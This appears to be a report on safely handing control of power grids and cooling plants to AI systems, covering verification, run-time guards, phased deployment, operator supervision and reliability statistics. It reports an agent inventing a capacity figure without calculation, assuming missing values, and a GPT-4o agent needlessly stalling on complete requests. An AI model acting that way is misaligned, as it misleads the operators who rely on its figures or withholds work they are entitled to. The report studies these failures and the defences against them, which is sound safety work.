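| 57 | 7 | 42 | 75 | 100 |
| 118 | 54 | 99 | 75 | 100 |
| 300 | 69 | 193 | 100 | 150 |
| 793 | 88 | 503 | 100 | 250 |

To reach this scale, the researchers used a verifier that computes simple upper and lower bounds on the network's output and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose, much as in the example above. During training, they also calculated a quick version of the bounds and penalised the network for its worst possible violation, not just for violations in the training data.

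The verifier can only test whether any violation exceeds a given size, so the researchers run it repeatedly to find the worst violation. If it proves that none exceeds that size, they try a smaller one. If it finds a counterexample or runs out of time, they try a larger one. This gives a guaranteed upper limit on the violation, though that limit may be well above zero.

For the networks that predict generator settings, the proven upper bound on generator voltage violations fell to zero on the 118-bus grid and to at most 0.1 of nominal voltage on the others. A violation of 0.1 would be as large as Grid-Mind's entire normal voltage band, which runs from 0.95 to 1.05 of nominal. The true worst case may be smaller, but an operator who relied on the proof would have to plan for the upper bound. Giraud and colleagues write that they verified all the operating limits of a large grid, by which they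 mean that they bounded the size of every violation, so some violations could still occur.

How much can be proved also depends on what the network predicts, and an operator would have to give up either some of the proof or some physical accuracy. If the network predicts only generator settings, a conventional solver does the rest of the calculation and balances supply and demand exactly. But the verifier can't trace its bounds through that solver, so the proof covers only limits at the generators. If the network predicts every voltage, the verifier can check all the limits, but the predictions don't quite balance supply and demand. This second design runs at least 6,780 times faster than solving the original problem, compared with 40 to 140 times for the first.

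A grid of 793 buses is still small, since Shamseldein puts production-scale grid models at more than 10,000. The proofs also hold only when demand is between 60% and 100% of its nominal level and all the grid's lines are in service. If demand drops to 55% on a public holiday, the proof no longer applies but the neural network still produces settings, so something has to check the conditions while the system runs. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed AI agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks, and found that researchers in all four fields rarely combine formal proof with run-time monitoring.

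### Guards that work while the system runs

A run-time guard is a simpler, separately checked component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the system runs. One example is the separate controller on the sample battery, which engineers can verify without verifying the AI system.

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out a well-known design, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers trust. In an AI version, each cycle would work as follows:

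1. The AI system proposes an action.
2. A decision module uses a trusted model of the equipment to predict the state that the action would lead to by the next check.
3. The module works out whether the simple controller could still keep the equipment within its limits from that state.
4. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the simple controller takes over.

A safety filter intervenes less drastically. It leaves the AI system in charge but replaces an unsafe action with the nearest permitted one, which mathematicians call projecting the action onto the permitted set:

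safe action = the permitted action u with the smallest distance |u − proposed action|

The sample battery's output may change by no more than 1 MW per minute. If it is discharging at 5 MW, the permitted range for the next minute is 4 to 6 MW. The filter would reduce a 9 MW command from the AI system to 6 MW and pass a 5.5 MW command unchanged.

Some limits are harder to enforce because the guard has to act before they are reached. The battery must always keep 30% of its 20 MWh, or 6 MWh, but it can't stop discharging instantly. From 8 MW, it takes eight minutes to ramp down to zero at 1 MW per minute, and it delivers another 0.53 MWh in that time. The guard may also take up to a minute to react, which uses up to another 0.13 MWh. It therefore has to step in when the charge falls to about 6.67 MWh.

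The calculation depends on accurate inputs. If the meter overstates the charge by 1 MWh, the guard will step in when the battery holds 5.67 MWh, which is already below the limit. The guard's sensors and model therefore need at least as much checking as the AI system, and ideally shouldn't share a meter with it. The guard must also act in the time available. One that checks every minute is too slow for a short circuit that has to be cleared within a fraction of a second, so that job has to stay with the protective relays.

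A guard also needs something safe to switch to. The battery can stop, but a regional dispatcher can't, because generation has to match demand at every moment. Its guard would need a conventional controller that can run the whole region from whatever state the AI system has left it in. In the antibiotic example from the previous section, a guard could cap how much each hospital receives, but it couldn't use a simple limit to check whether the right patients get the drug.

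### Why language-model agents need an outside check

Language-model agents are hard to verify by proof, partly because of their size. The largest network that Giraud and colleagues verified has 750 hidden neurons, while large language models have billions of parameters. A faster verifier wouldn't be enough, because a proof also needs a stated set of inputs and a permitted set of outputs. Nobody can list everything an operator might type, or define mathematically what makes a repair procedure correct. Agents also work in loops, and Al-Refai and colleagues point out that errors can build up from one step to the next and that some actions can't be undone. A proof about a single answer would therefore guarantee little about later actions in the sequence.

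Instructions don't solve the problem either, because a prompt that tells a model never to exceed a voltage limit makes a violation less likely but still possible. Dai and colleagues argue that once a separate checker enforces the limits, the language model only proposes actions, and a different process has to decide which ones to carry out. They support this with design reasoning and report no experiments, but Grid-Mind uses a similar design.

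In Grid-Mind, the language model reads a request, chooses among eleven tools and explains the results. Conventional solvers and a separate violation checker determine whether a connection passes. An early failure showed why this division matters, and that it offers no protection when the model doesn't use the solvers. When a user asked how much load one bus in a 118-bus test grid could take, the model DeepSeek-R1 gave a figure of about 127 MW without running any calculation. The calculated limit was 3.9 MW.

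Shamseldein responded with three defences. The prompt tells the model not to state figures that no tool has produced. Ordinary code detects questions about capacity and sends them to a search tool, bypassing the model. That tool runs a full assessment at the midpoint of the range, discards half the range and repeats, so it can narrow 0 to 500 MW to within 1 MW in about nine rounds. Finally, a scanner checks the model's answer for figures such as "40 MW" and adds a warning if no analytical tool ran during that exchange. The scanner doesn't trace each figure to its source, so an answer with one calculated figure and one invented one would carry no warning.

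In the main test, which used the model DeepSeek-V3, the agent chose the right tool, or correctly used none, in 42 of 50 scenarios (84%). It correctly read details such as the bus number and the power requested every time the test scored this. Most of its mistakes were asking for information it didn't need, which wastes time but doesn't approve any request. It passed 49 of 56 scenarios in a separate set.

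To test what the defences add, Shamseldein ran a further experiment with the capacity routing and the scanner switched off, putting eight capacity questions to each of two models. Neither model invented a figure, so the experiment couldn't show that the defences help. But eight questions are too few to show that the defences are unnecessary, because a model that invents a figure one time in ten would still get through all eight without doing so about 43% of the time.

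The agent is meant to recommend nothing and pass the case to a person if the solver fails to find a solution, required information is missing, or the agent can't trace a figure to a calculation. Shamseldein tested how the agent handled missing information. At first it responded correctly to only 2 of 15 incomplete requests, often filling the gaps with assumed values. It got all 15 right once ordinary code checked for the missing details and asked the user for them. That code applies a fixed rule outside the language model, so an engineer can read and test it.

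An agent can also be too cautious. On eight requests that contained all the necessary information, a version of the agent using GPT-4o kept asking for confirmation and never ran the assessment, so it made no dangerous recommendations but also did no useful work. A utility testing such an agent should therefore count needless escalations as well as wrong answers.

Shamseldein didn't measure how reliably the agent escalates when the solver fails or a figure has no source. When a figure can't be traced, the published procedure only adds a warning. He also hasn't compared the agent's numerical results with utility-grade studies of large, realistic grids. A utility could test the solver case with fairly little effort by giving the agent grid models that have no solution and counting how often it still recommends approval.

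## How is control handed over step by step, and can operators supervise it?

Once an AI system has passed its checks away from live equipment, the operator must decide who acts on its output. The table divides the handover into six phases. A gate between each phase and the next sets out the written conditions a system must meet before it gains authority or a wider operating domain. Demotion is the operator's return of a system to an earlier phase because it no longer meets stated conditions.

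| Phase | Who acts | New evidence | What it can't reveal | Grounds for demotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Nobody; the system runs on records or a simulator | Errors on known cases and simulated faults | Faults missing from the records or the simulator | A failed test sends the system back to its designers |
| Shadow mode | Existing controls and staff; the system's decisions go only into a log | How it copes with live data, including late and faulty readings | How equipment and people respond to its decisions | Late decisions, or proposals outside the limits |
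| Advisory mode | A person, who may follow the recommendation or refuse it | Results of the advice that people follow | Results of the advice they refuse | Error rate above the agreed level, or staff who no longer check the advice |
| Human-approved control | The system, after a person approves each action | Whether commands reach the equipment correctly and on time | What the system would do with nobody checking | An approved action that breaks a limit, or approvals too quick to be real checks |
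| Bounded automatic control | The system, within limits that something else enforces | Effects of long runs of its own decisions | Behaviour in rare conditions or outside the limits | Too many interventions by the run-time guard, or a failed switch to the fallback |
| Wider domain | The system, in more places or conditions | Performance in the new conditions | Conditions it still hasn't met | Any of the above at a new site, or drift |

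Demotion is usually too slow for an emergency. If the voltage on a feeder leaves the legal band, the fallback has to take over at once. The operator can then decide which phase the AI system may return to. It might go back to shadow mode after a meter fault, but it would go back to offline tests if a software update had changed its behaviour.

Not every system should reach the last phase. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields from banking to defence. They conclude that AI's authority has to fit the organisation's ability to check the results, and that more authority isn't better in itself. A tool that suggests repair schedules could stay in advisory mode permanently.

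One interviewee, a consultant on underwater vehicles for the energy industry, described a case in which engineers extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. During a later trial in a controlled environment, the $5 million vehicle went off course after its third obstacle and triggered its own kill switch. This separate safeguard worked, but the engineers learned about the fault later than they should have.

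### What shadow mode leaves out

Shadow mode is the first test on live data. The system makes decisions from live readings, but staff don't see the decisions and the equipment doesn't carry them out. Live data are often worse than the records suggest. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes preparing an AI system to run the cooling plants of two sites. The team found missing data, sensors stuck at one value, and sensors whose units differed from those in the safety limits. A shadow run can expose such problems before they lead to a bad command.

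*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for AI control of liquid cooling in data centres, recommends shadow mode as a way to verify performance on real data "without any risk". Shadow mode avoids risk to the equipment but, like back-testing, it can't fully verify performance, because only the existing controller's decisions take effect.

Suppose an optimiser runs in shadow mode at a waterworks with a 500 m³ tank, and every hour it proposes pumping 10 m³ less than the existing controller does. The existing controller keeps refilling the tank, so each proposal starts from a healthy level and looks harmless. If the optimiser were in charge and kept making the same reduction, the tank would hold 240 m³ less after a day. The optimiser might instead pump more as the level fell. The log can't show which would happen, because the level never fell during the trial.

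Running shadow mode for longer doesn't solve this problem. Many conventional controllers follow fixed rules, so their settings rarely vary. Luo and colleagues trained a model on less than a year of records from such a controller. It predicted energy use well, but its predictions often stayed the same when the researchers changed the proposed settings. The settings had hardly varied in the records, so the model could make accurate predictions from the weather, the demand and the state of the plant alone. An optimiser needs to predict the effect of different settings, and another year of the same records would have contained little information about that.

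To detect the problem, the researchers took real situations, changed one setting at a time and compared the model's response with what engineers expected. For example, running two chillers instead of one at low demand should raise the predicted energy use, but some early models predicted no change. The researchers came to decide whether to deploy a new model mainly by its average score over a few dozen such relationships. They eventually trained the model only on data from periods when the AI system had been in control, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much data.

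During shadow mode, an operator can start to fill the gap by having the existing controller make small, planned changes within its normal limits. That shows how the equipment responds to those changes, but not how a long run of the AI system's own decisions would turn out.

### Advice and approval

In advisory mode, people carry out some of the system's recommendations, so the effects of those recommendations can be observed. But people choose which ones to follow, which distorts the record. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, staff follow 900, and nine of those turn out badly. The recorded failure rate is 1%. If 40 of the 100 refused recommendations would also have turned out badly, the system acting alone would have had a failure rate of 4.9%, nearly five times the recorded rate.

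Staff should therefore log each refusal and its reason, so that engineers can try the refused actions in a simulator. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems*, want similar records from AI systems that assist with grid research, including failed runs, approvals and human interventions. They argue that more autonomy is justified only when people can review the evidence and control what the system's tools do. Their proposal is for research, but live control needs such records at least as much.

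Human-approved control tests the connection to the equipment while a person still makes the decision, but it may weaken the human check. In advisory mode, an operator who follows the advice has to enter the settings by hand and may notice a wrong value while doing so, whereas approval may take one click.

### Google moves from advice to control

Google moved its data-centre cooling from AI advice to automatic control. Cooling is a relatively forgiving task for an early trial, because energy use is a clear measure of performance and a conventional controller can take over. The results don't transfer directly to a power grid, where some faults must be cleared within a fraction of a second.

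*DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the advisory phase. Evans and Gao trained neural networks on past sensor data to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended actions would stay within operating limits.

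The team tested the system at a live data centre, turning the recommendations on and off, and reported that cooling used 40% less energy. The PUE overhead, the part of the ratio above 1, fell by 15%. At a hypothetical site with a PUE of 1.12, that would lower the ratio to about 1.10 and cut the building's total energy use by 1.6%. The announcement shows one typical day of testing and gives no margin of error. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics later objected that the claim lacked peer review and that others could not reproduce it.

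In 2018 Google let the system control the cooling directly at several data centres (MIT Technology Review, *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*, 2018). Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* that operators had learned useful practices from the system's recommendations, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. They therefore justify removing the manual step by the workload, and offer no evidence that the operators' checks had become unnecessary.

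The new system chose settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If each careful check took two minutes, checking every decision would take 9.6 hours a day.

Google replaced the manual step with automatic checks. The system discarded low-confidence actions and compared the rest with limits the operators had set. The data centre's local controls then checked each instruction against their own limits. Operators could switch from AI control to the conventional rules at any time. Google also restricted the system to a narrower operating range and accepted smaller savings as a result.

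The reported savings, measured against performance before AI control, rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. The system had more data by then, but the seasons had also changed, and a comparison with past performance cannot easily separate the two effects. In its account, Google mentions no phase of human-approved control between the advisory stage and direct control.

### Two live trials with a better comparison

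Luo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, adapted Google's method to two plants that chill water for air conditioning, one serving several university buildings and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI system and Trane's conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. Under the AI system, the plant used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site.

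Every five minutes, the system worked as follows:

1. It took 50 measurements from the plant and generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, all within fixed limits.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 measurements that had limits of their own, such as water temperature.
3. The system discarded any combination whose predictions came too close to a limit, and left a wider margin when the ten networks disagreed.
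4. It usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement between the networks. In 5% of cases, it tried a promising but uncertain combination to collect new data.

Suppose the water temperature must not exceed 45°F (7.2°C), and the networks predict 44.6°F on average with a standard deviation of 0.6°F. The system adds the two, gets 45.2°F and rejects the combination. This margin helps when the networks' predictions differ, but all ten can be wrong together if they were trained on data from the same faulty sensor. The fourth step also calls for caution elsewhere. At 288 decisions a day, it results in about 14 deliberate experiments a day on live equipment, which a grid operator could allow only within very tight limits.

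The system could guarantee that its settings stayed within their limits, but it could keep the water temperature within limits only if its predictions were right. On most of the limits for measurements, it did about as well as the conventional controller, which also broke some of them.

Writing the limits down was hard because the building managers could recognise a bad situation but had never had to list every rule in advance. Some combinations of rules left no permitted action, so control returned to the conventional controller. The conventional controller also sometimes took actions that the rules forbade the AI system to take, so the team relaxed those rules. Comparing the two controllers can show which limits are too tight, but it may not show which are too loose.

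The system also learned to compensate for faulty sensors. One chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor, so a set point of 45°F produced water at 43°F. The system learned to use a set point of 47°F, which produced water at the permitted 45°F and saved energy. If a technician then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same set point would produce water at 47°F and exceed the limit. The researchers saw a sensor's readings jump after recalibration, but they don't report that it caused this problem. An operator could temporarily return the system to shadow mode after any recalibration.

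The arrangements for withdrawing the system are a useful model for demotion because a fault could reduce its authority without anyone's approval, but only a person could restore it. Control returned automatically to the conventional controller if the AI system broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Either company could also withdraw the system manually. Trane had to flip a switch to restore AI control.

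The savings are more convincing than Google's earlier figures, but they don't show which parts of the design were responsible. The researchers fixed software during the trials and had no time to test each safeguard separately. Savings were smaller when hot weather and high demand pushed the equipment close to full capacity, leaving little to optimise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the work as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It doesn't count Google's own data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning (software that learns from the results of its actions) because it found no public primary source confirming it.

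### What has followed

Later projects have reported savings from quite different methods. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a controller that was trained on a physics-based simulator and that the company has used since 2021 to adjust airflow. At one pilot region, the controller cut supply fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4% on average.

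By contrast, *Data Center Cooling System Optimization* (2025) argues that controllers trained in simulators are hard to deploy in real data centres, and presents one that learns from historical records instead. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, the method saved 14–21% of energy in a working data centre. Meta's pilot is a counterexample to the claim about simulators. Learning from records is also difficult, since the old controller may never have used the settings that matter.

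Some evidence also supports keeping a check outside the learned controller. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reviews work in which a controller first learned to imitate existing practice and a separate step then corrected its unsafe actions. This combination broke temperature limits much less often than controllers that were only penalized for violations during training, and it still saved substantial power. According to the review, researchers rarely connect a model's prediction accuracy to the energy it saves, so an accurate forecast alone is weak evidence for moving to the next stage of deployment.

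*Data Center Cooling System Optimization* reported in 2025 that most data centres still used conventional, hand-tuned controllers. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that the double-digit savings reported for AI aren't always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site can achieve. Companies now sell AI cooling systems, and the chief executive of one vendor is Jim Gao, who co-wrote both Google announcements, according to Phaidra's *Breakthrough AI-driven liquid cooling management*. A buyer would still need to repeat the phases at its own site, because each plant has different equipment, sensors and limits.

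### Does a person in the loop catch the errors?

Three of the six phases seem to rely on a person to prevent harm, by running the existing controls or by checking what the AI system proposes. In the advisory and approval phases, this works only if the person notices when the system is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to favour automated advice over other evidence, may lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because the system raised no alarm.

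Improving a system's accuracy can weaken the operator's supervision of it. Suppose a system makes 288 recommendations a day, 1% of them wrong, and an operator catches 90% of the wrong ones. About two bad actions a week get through. The system is then improved so that only 0.1% of its recommendations are wrong, and the operator sees a wrong one about every three and a half days. If long runs of good advice reduce the catch rate to 30%, about 1.4 bad actions a week still get through. The system makes 90% fewer errors, but the number of bad actions falls by only 30%. These catch rates are invented, and an operator who hasn't measured the real ones can't calculate how much protection approval adds.

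In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described why people struggle to supervise automated systems. Designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. People therefore get the hardest tasks with the least practice. They are also poor at watching for rare events over long periods. And if a computer makes the decisions because it can process more information faster than a person, a person can't fully check those decisions in real time.

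Bainbridge also pointed out that the first supervisors of an automated plant may have learned their skills by running it manually. Their successors won't have had that practice, so a manual fallback that works in the first years after automation may stop working as staff retire. CISA and ASD's ACSC likewise warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need during a failure.

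Too many alarms can cause the opposite error, because staff who have dismissed 50 false alarms are likely to be slower to respond to a real one. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes misuse, in which people rely on automation when they shouldn't, from disuse, in which they reject it although it could help. Training that only encourages staff to trust the system more, or less, would reduce one error at the risk of increasing the other.

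Practitioners nevertheless expect people to check less over time. Nearly everyone Bosch and colleagues interviewed in March and April 2026 said a person should be in the loop for now, approving or controlling what the AI does. Many expected a shift to having people on the loop, overseeing the system and stepping in when necessary. The underwater-vehicle consultant supported human approval in the energy industry but thought companies could "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew.

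Some interviewees also gave reasons to worry about that shift. One in banking said that employees who handed their thinking to AI lost the ability to judge its output. Practitioners in business software said that the work of checking AI output was growing faster than people's capacity to do it. In defence, the law rather than the technology currently prevents one company from removing human responsibility for lethal decisions. The study concerns generative AI in software development, and the researchers chose interviewees for their experience rather than as a representative sample. It shows what some practitioners expect, but not whether control-room staff could supervise safely from further away.

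### An experiment with a grid operator's task

Wenskovitch and colleagues at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) designed a way to test how people use AI advice in grid control. The task was contingency analysis, which means finding where the grid would fail the N-1 rule and deciding what to do about it. Operators normally rely on set procedures and their own experience for this. In the study, an early-stage neural network called ACAT recommended actions during a real-time grid simulation.

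The researchers combined several measurements because they could not tell from any single one whether the advice helped. They recorded how long the participant took, how much equipment the plan changed and how far the grid remained outside its limits. Questionnaires covered trust and workload, and a chest harness measured variation in the time between heartbeats, which tends to fall as mental effort rises. Scoring a plan was difficult because a contingency can have several good solutions, so an operator who rejects the recommendation may have found an equally good one.

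The study reports results from one pilot participant. That is enough to test the method and find software problems, but not to show how often operators accept wrong advice. Estimating that would require several working operators, scenarios with and without advice, and some deliberately wrong recommendations. If twelve operators each saw five wrong recommendations, there would be 60 chances to catch one. That might be enough to distinguish a 90% catch rate from a 50% rate, but not from an 85% rate.

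### Remedies and their evidence

Manual drills address the loss of skill most directly. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that staff keep up their manual skills and practise checking AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration or what they can see and hear. The agencies offer no trials showing how often staff need to practise. An operator could schedule one day a week without the AI system, giving up about 14% of its savings. People would have to run some of the process by hand that day. If conventional automation ran everything, the drill would test the fallback, as the alternate days in the cooling trials did, but give staff little practice.

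Staff also need enough time to respond. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They suggest safety thresholds or separate sensors to bring in a person. This helps only if that person has time to act. If a fault will push equipment past a limit in ten minutes, and an operator takes three minutes to notice it, five to find the cause and four to act, the response comes two minutes too late. The company should measure these times in unannounced drills. Where people are too slow, only an automatic safeguard can prevent the harm.

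Showing reasons with each recommendation has less certain benefits. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to ask for explanations but say it is still unclear whether current techniques are good enough for OT. Wenskovitch and colleagues cite studies in which greater transparency increased trust. More trust helps if staff are rejecting good advice, but a convincing explanation could also make wrong advice harder to reject. The safest reasons to show are probably ones staff can check independently, such as the meter reading behind a recommendation and the limit it is meant to keep the system within.

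A company can test how well operators check the AI's recommendations by planting wrong ones, with a safeguard that blocks any the operators approve. The share they catch could become a condition for moving to the next stage. If operators approve most of the planted errors, requiring their approval adds little safety. Until the catch rate improves, narrow limits enforced by separate equipment would protect the company better than an operator's approval.

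## How much safe operation justifies the next step?

Operators who want to give an AI system more authority usually cite a run of trouble-free days. How strongly that record supports the next step depends on the failure rate they have to rule out, what they knew beforehand, and how closely the next step resembles the last one.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same small chance p of failing each day, and the days are independent of one another. The chance of n clean days in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

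(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

The hypothetical dispatcher with full authority broke even at one blackout in 5,000 days. To show with 95% confidence that its blackout rate is no higher than that, the operator needs 15,000 days without a blackout, or 41 years. The bounded version broke even at one failure in 500 days, so the operator needs 1,500 days without a failure. Fifteen comparable and independent sites could together provide those in 100 days.

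A failure during the trial lengthens it considerably:

| Failures seen | 95% upper limit on the daily rate | Days needed, bounded version | Days needed, full authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 2,370 | 23,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 3,150 | 31,500 |

A good system can also fail this test through bad luck. To have a 90% chance of completing the trial without a failure, a system needs a failure rate about 28 times lower than the one the operator is trying to rule out, which for the bounded dispatcher is about one failure in 14,000 days.

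### Why testing alone runs out

The dispatcher's target of one failure in 5,000 days, or 120,000 hours, is modest compared with aviation's, where critical systems are meant to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to see a failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers with one copy would wait more than a million years on average. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and budgets rarely allow more than ten.

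Fixing faults as they appear doesn't close the gap, because the common faults appear first and the remaining ones are rare. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aviation target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

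Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what a clean run predicts. For an observer who knows nothing else about the system, a clean run of length t₀ gives this chance of a further clean period of length t:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 200 clean days, the chance of another 200 is therefore only 50%, and the chance of another 5,000 is about 4%.

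Systems that make decisions slowly are a partial exception, because engineers can test them faster than real time. If a program issues one plan a day and a simulator can check each plan in a tenth of a second, 15,000 simulated days take 25 minutes. Butler and Finelli acknowledge this but point out that testers must also work out whether each answer is correct. The result would also hold only for the simulator.

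An operator can instead design the service so that it doesn't depend on extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which a plant's designers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The plant must get the rest of its safety from separate, redundant equipment. Limiting the dispatcher's losses works the same way and cuts the trial from 41 years to about four.

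### What earlier evidence adds

An operator who looks only at clean days can also compare systems wrongly. Suppose a conventional controller has run for 10,000 clean days and an AI system for 200. The upper limits on their failure rates are 0.03% and 1.5% a day. Neither has failed, but the AI system looks 50 times more dangerous only because its record is shorter. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious limits can backfire when people reuse them in later decisions, and recommends using all the available information about the system.

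Bayes's theorem provides a way to do this. Suppose that proofs and hardware tests have made an operator 90% sure that a system is sound, which here means that it will never fail within its operating domain. If it is unsound, it fails on 1% of days. An unsound system has a 13.4% chance of getting through 200 days without a failure (0.99²⁰⁰), so after 200 clean days the chance that the system is sound is:

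0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.134) = 98.5%

Before the trial began, however, the chance of a failure during it was 0.1 × (1 − 0.134), or about 8.7%. The operator can get the evidence only by taking that risk, so the first domain must be one where a failure would be tolerable.

The gain in confidence also depends on how often an unsound system would fail:

| Failure rate if unsound | Confidence after 200 clean days | Chance of a failure during the trial |
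|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 days | 98.5% | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 days | 91.7% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 5,000 days | 90.4% | 0.4% |

The 200-day trial removes most of the doubt about frequent faults but hardly any about rare ones. In the last row, which uses the break-even rate for full authority, the trial barely changes the operator's confidence.

Nobody knows in advance how often an unsound system would fail. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives a method that doesn't require this rate. The operator states only the chance that the system is sound, and the method uses whatever failure rates would make the forecast worst. If that chance is 90%, a clean run supports 95% confidence that nothing will fail over a further period three times as long, called the confidence horizon. For the sample battery, 200 clean days would support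 600 more battery-days, which the operator could use as 600 days at one battery or 200 days at three.

Rapid expansion shortens the horizon. In one of the paper's examples, a company runs five driverless vehicles for two years without a mishap and then adds ten vehicles a month, which cuts the horizon to ten months. If the company adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) interprets aircraft certification in a similar way. Regulators first need enough confidence for about six months of flying by a small fleet, and those months then help justify the next six with a larger one.

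The weak point is the initial 90%. Littlewood and Strigini consider a developer whose last n projects all succeeded. If nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes out of eight would justify 90%. But the eight projects would have to resemble the new one closely, and someone would need to have shown that each product was reliable enough.

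A high starting figure is easier to defend for a run-time guard than for the AI system it monitors. Bishop and colleagues think a simple, well-verified safety monitor in a controlled setting such as a mine could plausibly be free of dangerous faults, but they don't generally expect this of complex control software built on machine learning. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) likewise treats conventional safety subsystems as grounds for confidence when engineers can verify them rigorously and they are enough on their own to prevent accidents.

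Even thorough safety assessments can be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. Strigini (2025) illustrates how much a small doubt matters. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models crash at most once in ten million flights, but the other 10% crash once in a hundred. A passenger who knows only that a model is new accepts a crash risk of up to about one in 1,000 on each flight, nearly all of it from the less safe 10%.

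### What breaks the inference

All these calculations assume that the system and its conditions stay the same. A software update breaks this assumption. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. If an operator updates the software every month, the current version never has more than about 30 clean days, so the upper limit on its failure rate never falls below roughly 10% a day. The earlier days still count if the operator can show that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, but this takes separate evidence. Drift can also make the record out of date, even without an update.

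The total number of safe days can hide how little the system has been tested in rare seasonal conditions. Suppose a region has six very hot days a year. After a year without failures, the exact formula gives a 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%, on the chance of failure on a very hot day, so the operator can't rule out a system that fails on more than a third of such days.

Sites may also fail together. If 15 batteries in one region run the same software and a heatwave affects them all, their 1,500 site-days cover only 100 different days of weather. The upper limit on the daily rate of heat-related failures is then about 3%, not 0.2%.

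In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) study what happens when an assessor doubts that tests are independent. In some of their scenarios, a clean record supports less confidence than a record with some failures, because a long clean run could also come from a system whose failures arrive in rare bursts. They also find that testing is futile if the assessor starts with too little confidence, since even good results eventually reduce that confidence.

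### From an easy domain to a harder one

A critic could object that phased deployment uses results from an easy domain, chosen because failures there do little harm, to justify a move to a harder one. Littlewood and Strigini's paper supports this objection. They write that a program's reliability varies considerably between environments, and that engineers have no measure of the stress an environment puts on software that would let them convert a reliability record from one environment to another.

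More recent work allows some evidence to carry over, but mostly in the less useful direction, to conditions that are probably no more dangerous. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a driverless vehicle that has operated through autumn and winter and is now entering spring and summer in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous than the old one, and wants to show that the vehicle fails in at most one in 1,000 traffic scenarios. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new season, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the vehicle meets this target. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season raises the figure to 89.9%.

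In this example, 1,000 old scenarios are worth about 120 new ones, and the benefit levels off as the old record grows. The vehicle also moves from the harder season to the easier one. An operator who starts in an easy domain and moves to a harder one can't claim that the new conditions are no worse.

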